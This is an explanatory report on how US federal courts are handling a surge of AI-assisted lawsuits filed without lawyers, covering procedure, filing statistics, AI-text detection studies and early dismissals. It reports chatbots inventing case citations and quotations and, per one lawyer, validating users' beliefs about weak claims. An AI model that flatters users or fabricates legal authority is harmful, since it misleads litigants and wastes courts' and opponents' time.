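# How US Federal Judges Are Responding to the Rise in AI-Assisted Lawsuits Filed Without a Lawyer

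## How a lawsuit without a lawyer moves through federal court

Since chatbots became widely available at the end of 2022, many more people have filed civil lawsuits in US federal courts without a lawyer, and a growing share of complaints contains AI-generated text. Federal judges have responded by dismissing defective complaints early, telling litigants what they must check if they use AI, and fining some of those who cite cases that do not exist. They have also barred some repeat filers from filing anything more without a judge's permission.

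A person who brings or defends a lawsuit without a lawyer is called a pro se litigant (Latin for "for oneself"). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), the main study of the recent rise in these lawsuits, traces the right to do so to section 35 of the Judiciary Act of 1789. The modern version of the right, in 28 U.S.C. 1654, covers only a person's own case. Someone who is not a lawyer therefore generally cannot argue their child's claim, and cannot represent a company they own.

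Prisoners who sue without lawyers follow partly separate rules. The worry about AI is mostly about non-prisoners who sue without lawyers. TechSpot describes them as people who cannot afford legal help or believe they can argue the case themselves.

### From complaint to judgment

Suppose a warehouse worker believes that her employer dismissed her for reporting sexual harassment, and no lawyer will take the case. To sue, she writes a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and explains in it why the dispute belongs in federal court. Federal courts mainly hear claims under federal law and disputes between citizens of different states with more than $75,000 at stake. Her claim falls under a federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so she must first take her grievance to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Once the agency sends her a notice of her right to sue, she has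 90 days to file her complaint in court. She can fill in a template from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts or write her own.

Then she pays the filing fee, which was $405 for a case filed in 2025 or most of 2026. Shah and Levy put that at about double the median fee in state courts. It combined the $350 fee set by *28 USC 1914* with a $55 administrative charge. The *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* of the Judicial Conference, the body of judges that makes policy for the federal courts, raise that charge to $61 on December 1, 2026, for a total of $411. If the worker cannot afford the fee, she sets out her income and debts and asks to proceed in forma pauperis, meaning without prepaying it. The U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule* exempts people with that status from the administrative charge. The status also subjects her complaint to screening under 28 U.S.C. 1915(e)(2),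 and a judge who finds the case frivolous or legally insufficient must dismiss it, often before the employer has heard of it.

The complaint goes to the clerk's office. Staff there open a case, give it a number, and enter the caption, which is the heading that names the court and the parties. They also record which of about eighty categories of lawsuit the case belongs to and list the complaint as the first entry on the docket, the case's public record. They have very little power to turn a paper away. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the clerk must not refuse a paper solely because it is not in the form the rules require.

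Clerks could once refuse some papers because of their form. In the Northern District of Illinois, a local rule let the clerk accept a document bound along the side only if a judge had ordered it. The court explained in *Transamerica Corp. v. National Union Fire Insurance Co. of Pittsburgh* (1992) that an amendment of December 1, 1991 had significantly changed the clerk's duties. According to a committee note to a later local rule in the same region, *Rule 400. Form of Papers Filed*, the clerk now accepts anything that arrives with the right fee, whatever its form, and takes improper papers to a judge, who decides whether to strike them. As a result, improper papers now take more official time than proper ones.

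The clerk's office assigns the case to a judge, usually at random. District judges are the trial judges who hold office for life under Article III of the Constitution, and only Congress can add to their number. Each court's district judges appoint magistrate judges, who serve renewable eight-year terms if they work full time. A district judge can refer motions to a magistrate judge, and if both sides consent, the magistrate judge can run the whole case and enter judgment. Without that consent, the magistrate judge writes a recommendation on a referred motion that could end the case, and the district judge decides the motion after the parties have had a chance to object. Many courts also employ staff attorneys, called pro se law clerks in some places. They are often the first court lawyers to read a self-represented person's filings, and they summarise them or draft proposed orders for the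 judges.

Next, the worker has to serve the employer, which means giving it formal notice of the lawsuit. She has 90 days to have the complaint and a summons delivered, and she can't deliver them herself. If she has in forma pauperis status, the court has a US marshal or someone else deliver them. The employer then usually has 21 days to answer the complaint or move to dismiss it.

An employer with a lawyer will often move to dismiss. To decide the motion, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. Under Rule 8, a complaint must contain a short and plain statement of the claim. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, the claim must also be plausible, meaning that the facts allow a reasonable inference that the defendant broke the law. "My employer retaliated against me" is not enough, because it is only a conclusion.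 If the worker writes that she reported the harassment on Monday, that her supervisor called her a troublemaker on Tuesday and that he fired her on Friday, she probably has enough. Most state courts require less. Shah and Levy note that a complaint in those courts only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about.

The judge must read her complaint less strictly than a lawyer's. This duty toward pro se litigants, called liberal construction, comes from *Haines v. Kerner*, a prisoner's case that the Supreme Court decided in 1972. If the worker has described retaliation under the heading "wrongful termination" and cited no statute, the judge should still recognise a retaliation claim. But the judge cannot supply facts that she left out or become her advocate. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* points out that courts still consistently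 refuse to exempt pro se litigants from procedural standards.

Judges have to read self-represented plaintiffs' filings charitably, which can be slow. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes handwritten filings "bordering on gibberish" that take judges a while to decode. A dismissal at this stage may not end the case, because judges often let a self-represented plaintiff amend the complaint, which can lead to a second motion to dismiss.

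A claim that survives goes into discovery, where the two sides exchange documents, put written questions to each other and question witnesses under oath. The parties are supposed to handle most of this themselves. When they can't, one of them files a motion, which usually goes to a magistrate judge. One such dispute arose in Sohyon Warner's fairly routine discrimination and retaliation suit against her former employer, Gilbarco, in the Eastern District of Michigan. She sued in 2024 with a lawyer, but the relationship broke down and she continued alone. Gilbarco asked the court to order her to hand over everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. She objected, and the court denied the request.

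Few cases reach a trial. The parties may settle, sometimes in a conference with a magistrate judge. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. A jury or the judge tries any remaining claims, the court enters judgment, and the losing side may appeal.

Appealing before a final decision seldom works. Solomon Jones sued several local bodies in Kankakee, Illinois over a series of tickets and arrests, and he filed motion after motion in the district court, including one that asked the judge to step aside. The judge declined, and Jones appealed. In *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department*, Scudder (2026) explained for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, that the court could not yet consider that refusal because it can generally review only final decisions, which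 resolve all claims against all parties. The court could review a separate order putting the case on hold, and it vacated that order because the state prosecution behind it had since ended in Jones's acquittal.

### Why every paper costs labour

Shah and Levy describe each docket entry as "a claim on the court's time". When a litigant files a motion, the clerk's office dockets it, the other side files a response, the litigant may file a reply, a staff attorney or law clerk reads all three, and the judge issues an order. With a reply, that single request produces four docket entries, even if it was hopeless from the start, unless the judge denies it without waiting for a response. In pro se cases, judges and their staff also look for frivolous claims, work out what unclear pleadings mean, and explain steps that a lawyer would have explained to a client. Shah and Levy observe that a magazine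 with too many submissions can hire editors or close for a month. A federal court cannot appoint extra district judges or decline to hear cases wholesale.

Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, certifies that after a reasonable inquiry the facts in it have support and the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A judge can penalise a breach. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, and Scudder accepted that the inquiry is different for someone without legal training. The rule does not apply to discovery, as the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law notes.

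Courts also have inherent powers, beyond the written rules, to control their own proceedings without a statute granting them that authority. Judges use these powers against bad-faith conduct that no rule squarely covers. The powers are also part of the basis for pre-filing orders, which require a named person to get permission before filing again.

### What a chatbot changes for a person without a lawyer

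Free help existed before chatbots, but it was general. Some courts run self-help centres. The Northern District of California's *Tips for Pro Se Filers* includes advice to read every paper immediately and meet every deadline. The Federal Bar Association has a book-length *Pro Se Litigants Handbook*. The federal court in Baton Rouge posts it online but warns readers not to contact the clerk's office with questions about it.

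The warehouse worker can describe her dismissal to a chatbot in her own words and get back the name of the statute, the step to take at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and a draft complaint laid out much as a lawyer would. When the employer moves to dismiss, she can paste in the motion, ask what it means, and have a response ready before the deadline. This costs her next to nothing. Shah and Levy date the change particularly from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. They add that someone who didn't know the law gave her a claim may learn of it from a chatbot, and sue where she would otherwise have let the matter drop.

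Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, has had some success so far using AI to sue without a lawyer. According to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the case. He and his son Stanley then sued four universities, alleging racial discrimination in admissions. Zhong has no legal training, and English is his second language. He used AI to draft the complaints, digest hundreds of pages of briefs and precedents, and check the other side's filings for bad citations and gaps in logic. He has partly defeated a motion to dismiss in one of the suits.

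Some judges also see a benefit for themselves. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than ones the litigants wrote themselves, because she can generally follow the argument. When she asked litigants in hearings why they wanted a piece of evidence, they used to mumble timidly. Now they answer confidently after rehearsing with a chatbot.

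Braswell added that she has to be careful because some of these motions contain invented material. A language model generates text that fits its context, and legal citations follow a rigid pattern, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. It can also attribute an invented quotation to a real case, which is harder to catch because the reader has to open the case to see that the words aren't there. The Seventh Circuit judges found quotations in Jones's reply brief that do not appear in the two real cases it cited for them. Jones denied using AI. The judges doubted him, partly because the brief's formatting was so clean and professional, but they imposed no penalty. Scudder wrote that they had no reason to believe Jones had the training or resources to check legal citations.

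Usually, nobody discovers an invented case until the opposing lawyer or the court tries to look it up. Oscar Brownfield, who was suing his employer, an Oklahoma school district, filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The defence asked for $7,000 to cover the work of reviewing and answering it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). A magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500, so the $7,000 is best read as the defence's own estimate of the cost.

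Length is a more ordinary problem. A layperson who once needed days to write another twenty pages can now generate them with a prompt, but Rule 8 still requires a short and plain statement of the claim. James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about a self-represented plaintiff he opposed who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

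Chatbots can also mislead people about whether they have a case and how much it is worth. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store. In settlement talks, the plaintiff asked for $700,000, far more than the claim could support. When Goddard asked whether the number came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff mumbled, "Well …" She had to explain the law to the plaintiff before she could suggest a lower figure.

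Or Cohen-Sasson, who directs the Miami Law & AI Lab, thinks chatbots have removed two filters on weak claims. He told Law360 Pulse that the difficulty of drafting a complaint used to put off many people, and that a lawyer might have warned others they would lose, whereas a chatbot tends to validate what its user already believes. His paper *The New Pro Se* (2026) compared freely written pro se complaints that bore the stylistic marks of AI with ones that did not. The AI-marked complaints cited more legal authority, but judges dismissed them more often. This fits his account but doesn't prove it, because he had to infer AI use from the text and people with weaker claims may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Shah and Levy looked at non-prisoner pro se cases as a whole and found little change in how they end.

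## How large the rise is and what it adds to the courts' work

About 11% of federal civil cases filed between 1999 and 2018, excluding prisoner cases, involved someone without a lawyer, according to *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (Gough and Taylor Poppe, 2020). The rate hardly changed over those two decades, even during the Great Recession and the wave of lawsuits over the Affordable Care Act. By the courts' fiscal year 2025 (FY2025), which ended that September, it had risen to 16.8%.

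The 16.8% comes from Shah and Levy, who combined three sets of records. The first is the U.S. Courts' yearly table, *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*. The second is a database kept by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, which records each case's type, its dates, how it ended and which side, if any, lacked a lawyer. Together they cover more than 4.5 million non-prisoner cases filed since FY2005. The third is a set of 46 million docket entries from PACER, the courts' electronic records system, which show activity within the cases. Only 54 of the 94 district courts publish their full docket feed, but those courts receive about 80% of non-prisoner pro se cases.

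### Counting the cases

Between FY2005 and FY2022, the courts received an average of 23,210 non-prisoner pro se cases a year. In FY2025 they received 41,490, or 79% more. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* says such lawsuits have "nearly doubled", which is a fair description of the number of cases, though their share of cases rose by about half.

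| Fiscal year | Non-prisoner pro se cases | Share in the official table | Share in the case database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 23,210 (average) | about 11% | about 14% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

The database gives higher pro se shares mainly because it has fewer cases. Its FY2025 share implies a total of about 222,000 cases, compared with 247,000 in the official table. Most of the difference is probably mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one recalled product. Shah and Levy could remove these claims from the database individually, but the official table has only district totals. Lawyers bring most such claims, so including them lowers the pro se share.

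The number of pro se filings is a steadier measure of the rise than their share of all cases, because the share also depends on how many cases lawyers file. In FY2023 pro se filings were already 18% above their old average, but the official share stayed flat because lawyers filed many cases that year too. In FY2024 lawyers filed fewer, and the share rose to 14.5%. If the total had stayed at its FY2023 level (roughly 240,000, working back from the published share), the FY2024 share would have been about 13%.

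The official U.S. Courts tables, however, show a fall in non-prisoner pro se cases, from 54,675 in FY2024 to 41,788 in FY2025. The Northern District of Florida accounts for the fall. It reported about 196,000 such cases in FY2020, 23,197 in FY2024 and 298 in FY2025. Shah and Levy treat these as a mass-filing anomaly and exclude the district. Subtracting its cases from the official totals gives exactly their counts for FY2024 and FY2025.

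The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports a higher figure, with pro se litigants filing about a third of all new federal lawsuits and appeals. That figure includes prisoners, who filed 48,183 of the 89,971 pro se civil cases in FY2025.

Non-prisoner civil filings were about 31,170 above their old average in FY2025, and pro se cases made up 59% of that growth. That share varies by year. In FY2024, lawyers filed fewer cases than their average, so pro se cases accounted for all the growth. Shah and Levy see no net fall in represented filings over the period, which suggests that many of the new pro se litigants would not otherwise have sued. But they can't rule out that some people dropped their lawyers and other represented cases replaced theirs.

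Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs. Cases in the database with only the plaintiff unrepresented rose from an average of 19,705 a year between FY2015 and FY2022 to 39,167 in FY2025, while cases with only the defendant unrepresented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. This is the pattern one would expect if something had made lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff can decide not to sue if it is too much trouble, but a defendant has to respond either way.

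### What the extra cases add to the docket

Shah and Levy counted the docket entries each case produced in its first 180 days. For cases filed between April and June 2025, the latest they could follow for that long, the average court had 158% more pro se docket entries than before AI.

The 158% increase is for a court's whole pro se docket, though some coverage applies it to each case. Kim, for instance, says the number of filings within these cases more than doubled. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Dividing the total increase by the per-case increase (2.58 by 1.38) shows that the number of cases per court rose by about 87%. The average court went from about 61 pro se cases a quarter, with 17 entries each, to about 114 by mid-2025, with 23 each. Most of the extra activity therefore comes from the increase in cases.

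The 158% increase is also the peak of a steep rise. The average increase from late 2022 to mid-2025 was 64%, and Shah and Levy see the effect beginning only in 2025.

Entries are only a rough measure of labour, because a one-line notice from the clerk and a sixty-page motion each count as one. The count also includes the other side's responses and the judge's orders, so the pro se litigant wrote only some of the 23 entries. Entries in represented cases also rose 23% over the same period, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case, and Shah and Levy suspect that lawyers are using AI to write more as well. Pro se cases used to generate slightly fewer entries than represented ones and now generate slightly more.

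Despite all this, pro se cases are not taking longer. The only recent cases that have finished are the quick ones, so averaging their durations would make the courts look faster than they are. Shah and Levy therefore measured the fraction of cases that closed within 180 days, counting only those filed at least 180 days before the end of 2025. For cases filed since FY2023, that fraction stayed within its pre-pandemic range. They found much the same at 90 days and at one year, although the one-year test can't include any case filed in 2025, when docket activity rose most. Represented cases didn't slow down noticeably either.

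With nearly twice as many cases coming in, the courts have to close nearly twice as many to keep durations stable. Before AI, about 2,000 pro se cases a quarter ended within 180 days of filing. By mid-2025 more than 4,000 did, with a broadly similar mix of outcomes. Judges and staff may be working longer hours or spending less time on each case, but docket records can't show which because they don't include hours worked.

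### Which kinds of lawsuit grew

Chatbots should help most in cases where the paperwork is the hard part. Someone with a civil rights complaint mainly has to set out what happened in a form that fits the law, while a patent claim also requires expert witnesses and a long period of discovery.

To test this, Shah and Levy ranked 86 categories of lawsuit by how often people had handled them without a lawyer ("pro se") before AI, then split the list so that each half held about the same number of cases. They called the half with higher pro se rates "simple". It includes civil rights (51% pro se before AI), foreclosure (31%) and employment (18%). The "complex" half includes insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). After 2022 the pro se share rose steeply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex half. Moving the dividing line up or down the list made little difference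 to the result.

Shah and Levy's docket figures imply that the average court went from about 49 pro se cases a quarter to about 92 in the simple half, a rise of 88%, and from about 12 to between 21 and 22 in the complex half, a rise of 80%. They conclude that the rise is essentially absent from complex categories. That is true of the pro se share of cases but much less so of the number, since a share that starts at 4% can double and gain only four percentage points.

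Entries per case rose by 48% in simple pro se cases, from 16.4 to 24.3, but hardly changed in complex ones (19.0 to 19.2). So although more people are suing alone over complicated matters, each of their cases generates about as much paperwork as such cases did before.

A good part of the growth in complex cases may come from Vermont. The federal court there used to receive about 45 non-prisoner pro se cases a year, but it received 307 in FY2023 and 1,121 in FY2024. Almost all the additional cases came from immigrants waiting for US Citizenship and Immigration Services to decide their applications for green cards and other benefits. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that would require officials to do their duty and decide the applications. Online groups recommended Vermont because the court was small and quick and the rules on where to sue allowed it. If Vermont is among the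 54 courts with full docket feeds, its petitions would account for about half of the extra complex cases, and the growth without them would be around 40%.

The study's clearest account of how someone used AI to sue also comes from Vermont. Shah and Levy reproduce a Reddit guide by someone who said they knew nothing about law, asked Microsoft Copilot for a petition, and then paid a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to check it. But the guide dates from December 2024, after Vermont's busiest fiscal year had ended. People sharing a good template on a forum could also have produced many of the same petitions without a chatbot.

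The petitions raise the national share only slightly. Without Vermont, the FY2024 share in the case database would be about half a percentage point lower. Vermont accounted for about an eighth of that year's increase over the old national average and about a twentieth of the increase in FY2025.

The growth is widespread. Non-prisoner pro se filings rose in 90 of the 94 districts between FY2024 and FY2025, and Vermont was one of the four where they fell. Shah and Levy found that the FY2025 count exceeded the highest annual count before AI in all but six states. A change in one court's policy or one city's legal aid budget could not explain growth across so many districts.

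### What judges and lawyers report

Patrick Schiltz, the chief judge of the federal court in Minnesota, has called the surge in AI-assisted pro se filings an "existential threat", according to *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert to businesses from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. His court's non-prisoner pro se cases rose by 41% in a year, from 314 in FY2024 to 443 in FY2025. They made up about a tenth of the court's non-prisoner civil cases in FY2025, so the phrase makes more sense as a worry about future growth than as a description of that year's caseload.

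Strom (2026) reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, found a 49% rise in pro se employment lawsuits in 2025. He also cited a 69% rise in federal Fair Housing Act suits filed without a lawyer.

The most detailed account from a judge comes from Scott Varholak, chief magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. He spoke on December 2, 2026, at an event the court had advertised as a look back at his ten years on the bench. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reported his statement that the court had averaged 3,500 civil cases a year during his first eight years. He said he would bet "a lot of money" on 7,000 for 2026. His own docket had grown from 252 cases when he started to 534.

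Varholak described district and magistrate judges as "all equally crushed", though for different reasons. Immigration detainees are filing about 100 habeas corpus petitions a week in Colorado, each asking a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. The petitions need quick decisions, and getting the parties' consent to a magistrate judge caused delays, so they now go to district judges. Magistrate judges like Varholak are busy with motions from pro se litigants, many of whom use AI, because district judges routinely refer those motions to them. He finds that the AI-assisted filings are longer, and that litigants now object to routine rulings that people would normally let pass.

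At 100 a week, habeas petitions would come to 5,200 a year, more than the entire increase from 3,500 to 7,000, so the doubling of Colorado's caseload is weak evidence about the effect of chatbots. In the official tables, the court's non-prisoner pro se cases rose only slightly, from 631 in FY2024 to 653 in FY2025, though the FY2026 figure could be quite different. Varholak's docket is better evidence, because magistrate judges no longer receive the habeas petitions. But his comparison goes back to 2016, and longer filings and extra objections would add to his work without increasing the number of cases.

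### Immigration petitions and the later figures

The same caution about crediting AI applies nationally, because immigration lawsuits may account for much of the recent jump in filings. Civil filings of every kind grew by 4% in FY2025, to 303,563, according to U.S. Courts. Its *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* records 359,059 in the twelve months to June 2026. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court records, counted 41,887 immigration lawsuits in the year to March 2026, about as many as all the non-prisoner pro se cases of FY2025. The Washington Examiner's *Wrongful detention suits fuel unprecedented uptick in federal cases* reported nearly 3,500 habeas cases in the Western District of Texas alone between October 2025 and March 2026. That court had received 5,232 civil cases of all kinds in all of FY2025.

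The quarterly tables that U.S. Courts published up to June 2026 do not count pro se cases separately, so FY2025 is the last full year with a national pro se count.

Shah and Levy's data may include some detained immigrants' petitions. They say they excluded cases under 28 U.S.C. 2241, the statute detained immigrants normally use, but their appendix lists code 463, the category for these petitions, among the simple case types they analysed.

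The headline count is probably unaffected, because it comes from the official table, which appears to count the petitions as prisoner cases. "Prisoner petitions" filed by lawyers rose from 39 in FY2024 to 279 in FY2025 in Massachusetts, and from 23 to 202 in the Southern District of California. Immigration arrests are the most likely reason for these increases.

Results based on the case database, including those on docket entries and case durations, could include some of the petitions. Before AI, people without lawyers filed roughly 650 of them a year, under 3% of the pro se cases in the database. Much of the increase in petitions came after September 2025, so the effect on the published results is probably small. Anyone who repeats the study with FY2026 data will have to exclude code 463.

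### AI-generated text in the complaints

None of the figures so far shows that anyone used AI. To check, Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026, using RECAP, a public archive of federal court documents. They removed the header that PACER adds to each complaint, then ran the complaints through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had written its contents.

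Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. Almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write those, so false alarms must be rare. Pangram flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. Because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 24%.

The sample covers all complaints, including those that lawyers wrote, but the ArentFox Schiff alert gives the 18% as a share of pro se complaints. The sample leans towards lawyers' cases because RECAP depends on uploads from its users, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. The true pro se figure could well be higher, as Shah and Levy expect if people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do.

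Some of the flagged complaints almost certainly came from lawyers. Pro se cases made up at most about a fifth of filings in the FY2025 data, and a smaller share of the sample than normal. Nearly every pro se complaint would have had to contain AI text for them to account for the whole 18%.

Cohen-Sasson directly examined 12,842 pro se complaints from FY2018 to FY2025, all in civil rights cases or a mixed category called "other statutory" cases. He measured three features that researchers associate with AI prose: more uniform sentence lengths, a higher density of words common in chatbot output, and a more varied vocabulary. He did not use a commercial detector. He ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote this way before chatbots, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that met the same test.

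The net increase was 13.9% among complaints written without a court's form, 4.3% among complaints on forms, and 9.8% for the two together. The lower figure for forms makes sense, since a form leaves less room for pasted text.

Cohen-Sasson checked whether the measure was detecting AI use or just a drift in style. The share of freely written complaints that strongly showed all three features rose from 2.1% before ChatGPT to 8.3% afterwards. This is fairly persuasive evidence of AI use, because there is no particular reason for unrelated changes in style to appear in the same documents. He also found that the flagging rate closely tracked ChatGPT's weekly users and Google searches for "AI". That is weaker evidence, since almost anything that rose steadily between 2023 and 2025 would track them too.

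In his sample, 79% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared earlier, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones. This suggests that the increase does not come from just a few habitual litigants using chatbots. Shah and Levy similarly conclude from a preliminary check of last names that repeat filers are filing somewhat more, but new filers account for more of the increase.

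The share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number who paid therefore grew faster than the number who didn't, so the growth doesn't come mainly from the poorest litigants either. Women may be slightly more common among the plaintiffs with flagged complaints (20% against 15%), but the difference is borderline and Cohen-Sasson had to guess gender from names.

AI use also seems to vary by region. He flagged a third of the freely written complaints in the Tenth Circuit, which includes Colorado, and 15% in the Ninth, which includes the West Coast.

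### How much of the rise AI caused

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to show that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of courts for comparison. They argue that the pro se rate barely moved for twenty years and then turned upwards, and that this change is hard to explain without AI. They accept that demographic change, a cut in legal aid or a cultural shift could in principle produce some of the same patterns.

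Prisoners offer a rough comparison group in the official tables, because few of them can use a chatbot. Between FY2024 and FY2025, pro se petitions from prisoners rose by 7%, and some of that increase probably reflects detained immigrants. Pro se cases from everyone else, excluding Northern Florida, rose by 32%. Prisoners sue over different things and under different rules, so this is far from a clean experiment, but the difference makes it less likely that the rise came from a general change in the courts that affected everyone without a lawyer.

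The timing of the rise loosely matches the release of AI tools. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during FY2023, but the official pro se share did not change that year. Cohen-Sasson measured the share of cases with a pro se plaintiff and found no statistically significant jump when ChatGPT was released. But that share, which had been rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, then began rising by about three points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of FY2025.

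The use of a new technology usually accelerates gradually, as people hear about it and the tools improve. But many other social changes follow the same pattern, and a gradual rise has no sharp date on which to test whether AI explains it.

His overall figure rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% after. The second number happens to be close to Shah and Levy's 16.8%, but it averages nearly three years of filings, whereas theirs covers only FY2025. The two studies also use the same database, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

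Part of the rise comes from a change in the mix of cases. The odds of a case having a pro se plaintiff rose about 60%, based on Cohen-Sasson's shares. When he compared cases of the same broad type in the same district, the increase was 36%. The rest comes from growth in the types of case or districts where people were already more likely to sue without a lawyer. AI could have caused some of that growth too, but so could other things that give people reasons to sue.

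The biggest gap in the evidence that AI caused the rise is in the text of the complaints. Since ChatGPT's release, pro se plaintiffs have filed about 6,400 cases a quarter, compared with about 4,150 before, so roughly a third of the recent cases are additional. Cohen-Sasson found visible signs of AI in only about a tenth of recent pro se complaints in the two groups of cases he examined. Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without a chatbot, which is unlikely, they would account for less than a third of the additional cases.

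The others may have used AI without leaving a trace in the text, for instance to learn that they had a claim or to translate their own account. Or they may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI. Cohen-Sasson suggests surveying litigants and court clerks. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that AI is a major cause of the increase, because no other explanation so far fits a rise that is nationwide, comes mostly from plaintiffs and coincides with a growing amount of AI text. But nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of the percentage due to AI.

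## Screening complaints and dismissing defective ones early

Someone at the court has to read every new complaint and decide whether the case can go ahead, whether or not a chatbot helped write it. Dismissing a hopeless case at this point may take only one order. If the case goes ahead, the court will probably have to consider its defects again when the defendant moves to dismiss.

### What the judge checks, and in what order

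Judges first check whether the court has jurisdiction. A federal court must dismiss a case it has no power to hear, no matter how late the problem is discovered, and the plaintiff must state facts showing that the case belongs there. In February 2026, Magistrate Judge William S. Brown made this check in *Mills v. Bluth*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina. The plaintiff, Anthony Mills, had asserted only that the court had jurisdiction "under federal law". Brown searched the complaint for a federal claim and found one unexplained accusation that the defendant had conspired to deprive people of due process. He then considered whether the parties were citizens of different states, but Mills had not stated where either of them lived.

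If the plaintiff has asked not to prepay the filing fee, the judge next decides whether to allow that. In *Carrillo v. Proud Boys* (2025), the judge refused, dismissed the complaint, and gave the plaintiff 14 days to file a new one and pay the fee. Missing that deadline would end the case.

If the plaintiff has asked for a fee waiver, the judge then applies 28 U.S.C. 1915(e)(2). Mills also sent his complaint to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, where Judge Henry Edward Autrey set out the statute's grounds for dismissal in *Mills v. Bluth*. A judge must dismiss the suit if the plaintiff's claim of poverty is untrue, if the suit is frivolous or malicious, if it fails to state a claim, or if it seeks money from someone who is immune. Judges, for example, are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings.

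A suit is frivolous if its factual claims are clearly baseless or its legal theory has no serious foundation. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, upheld the dismissal of one complaint as frivolous, according to Public Personnel Law's *Petitioner appealed a Federal District Court's dismissal of his complaint as frivolous* (2026). The complaint made allegations about presidents, celebrities and violent events, which the trial judge had attributed to delusion or fantasy. A suit is malicious if the plaintiff intends to harass someone. Autrey added that malicious suits also include those with allegations the plaintiff knows to be false and those that continue a long pattern of abusive repetition.

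Then the judge checks whether the complaint meets Rule 8. Some complaints fail because they contain too little. In *Mills v. Bluth* (2026), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found that Mills had not stated what happened, when or where it happened, or how it harmed him.

Other complaints contain too much. Edward Hoid, who sued in Colorado over news reports that he had beaten a man to death, filed a second amended complaint that ran to 149 pages and stopped in the middle of a sentence. It listed 36 defendants, including Google, several judges and a law firm, but none of its 37 claims was against 12 of them. The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and neighbouring states, agreed in *Hoid v. KNOP-2 News* (2026) that this broke Rule 8. Judges in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, call such a complaint a "shotgun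 pleading" when a defendant can't tell which facts are meant to support which claim.

If the complaint fails, the judge has to decide whether the plaintiff can try again. If the judge grants leave to amend, the case stays open and the plaintiff can file a new version. Dismissal without prejudice normally closes the case but lets the plaintiff sue again. Dismissal with prejudice bars the plaintiff from bringing the claim again.

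A filing deadline can make a dismissal without prejudice as final as one with prejudice. The warehouse worker had 90 days from the date of her right-to-sue notice to sue. If a judge dismisses her complaint without prejudice on day 120, those 90 days will generally have kept running while the lawsuit was pending, so she will be too late to file another. Giving her leave to amend the complaint instead would preserve her claim.

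### When the plaintiff has paid the fee

Courts generally apply the screening statute only to plaintiffs who ask for a fee waiver. If a plaintiff has paid the filing fee, the judge needs another source of authority to dismiss the case before the defendant asks.

Every federal court has the power to dismiss the worst cases early. The Supreme Court observed in 1989 that federal courts could almost certainly dismiss frivolous suits even if no statute authorised it. Brown's report in South Carolina collects appellate decisions on the same point. The Second and Fourth Circuits allow a judge to dismiss a frivolous complaint even if the plaintiff has paid the filing fee, and the Ninth allows a judge who finds no jurisdiction to dismiss before the court has issued a summons.

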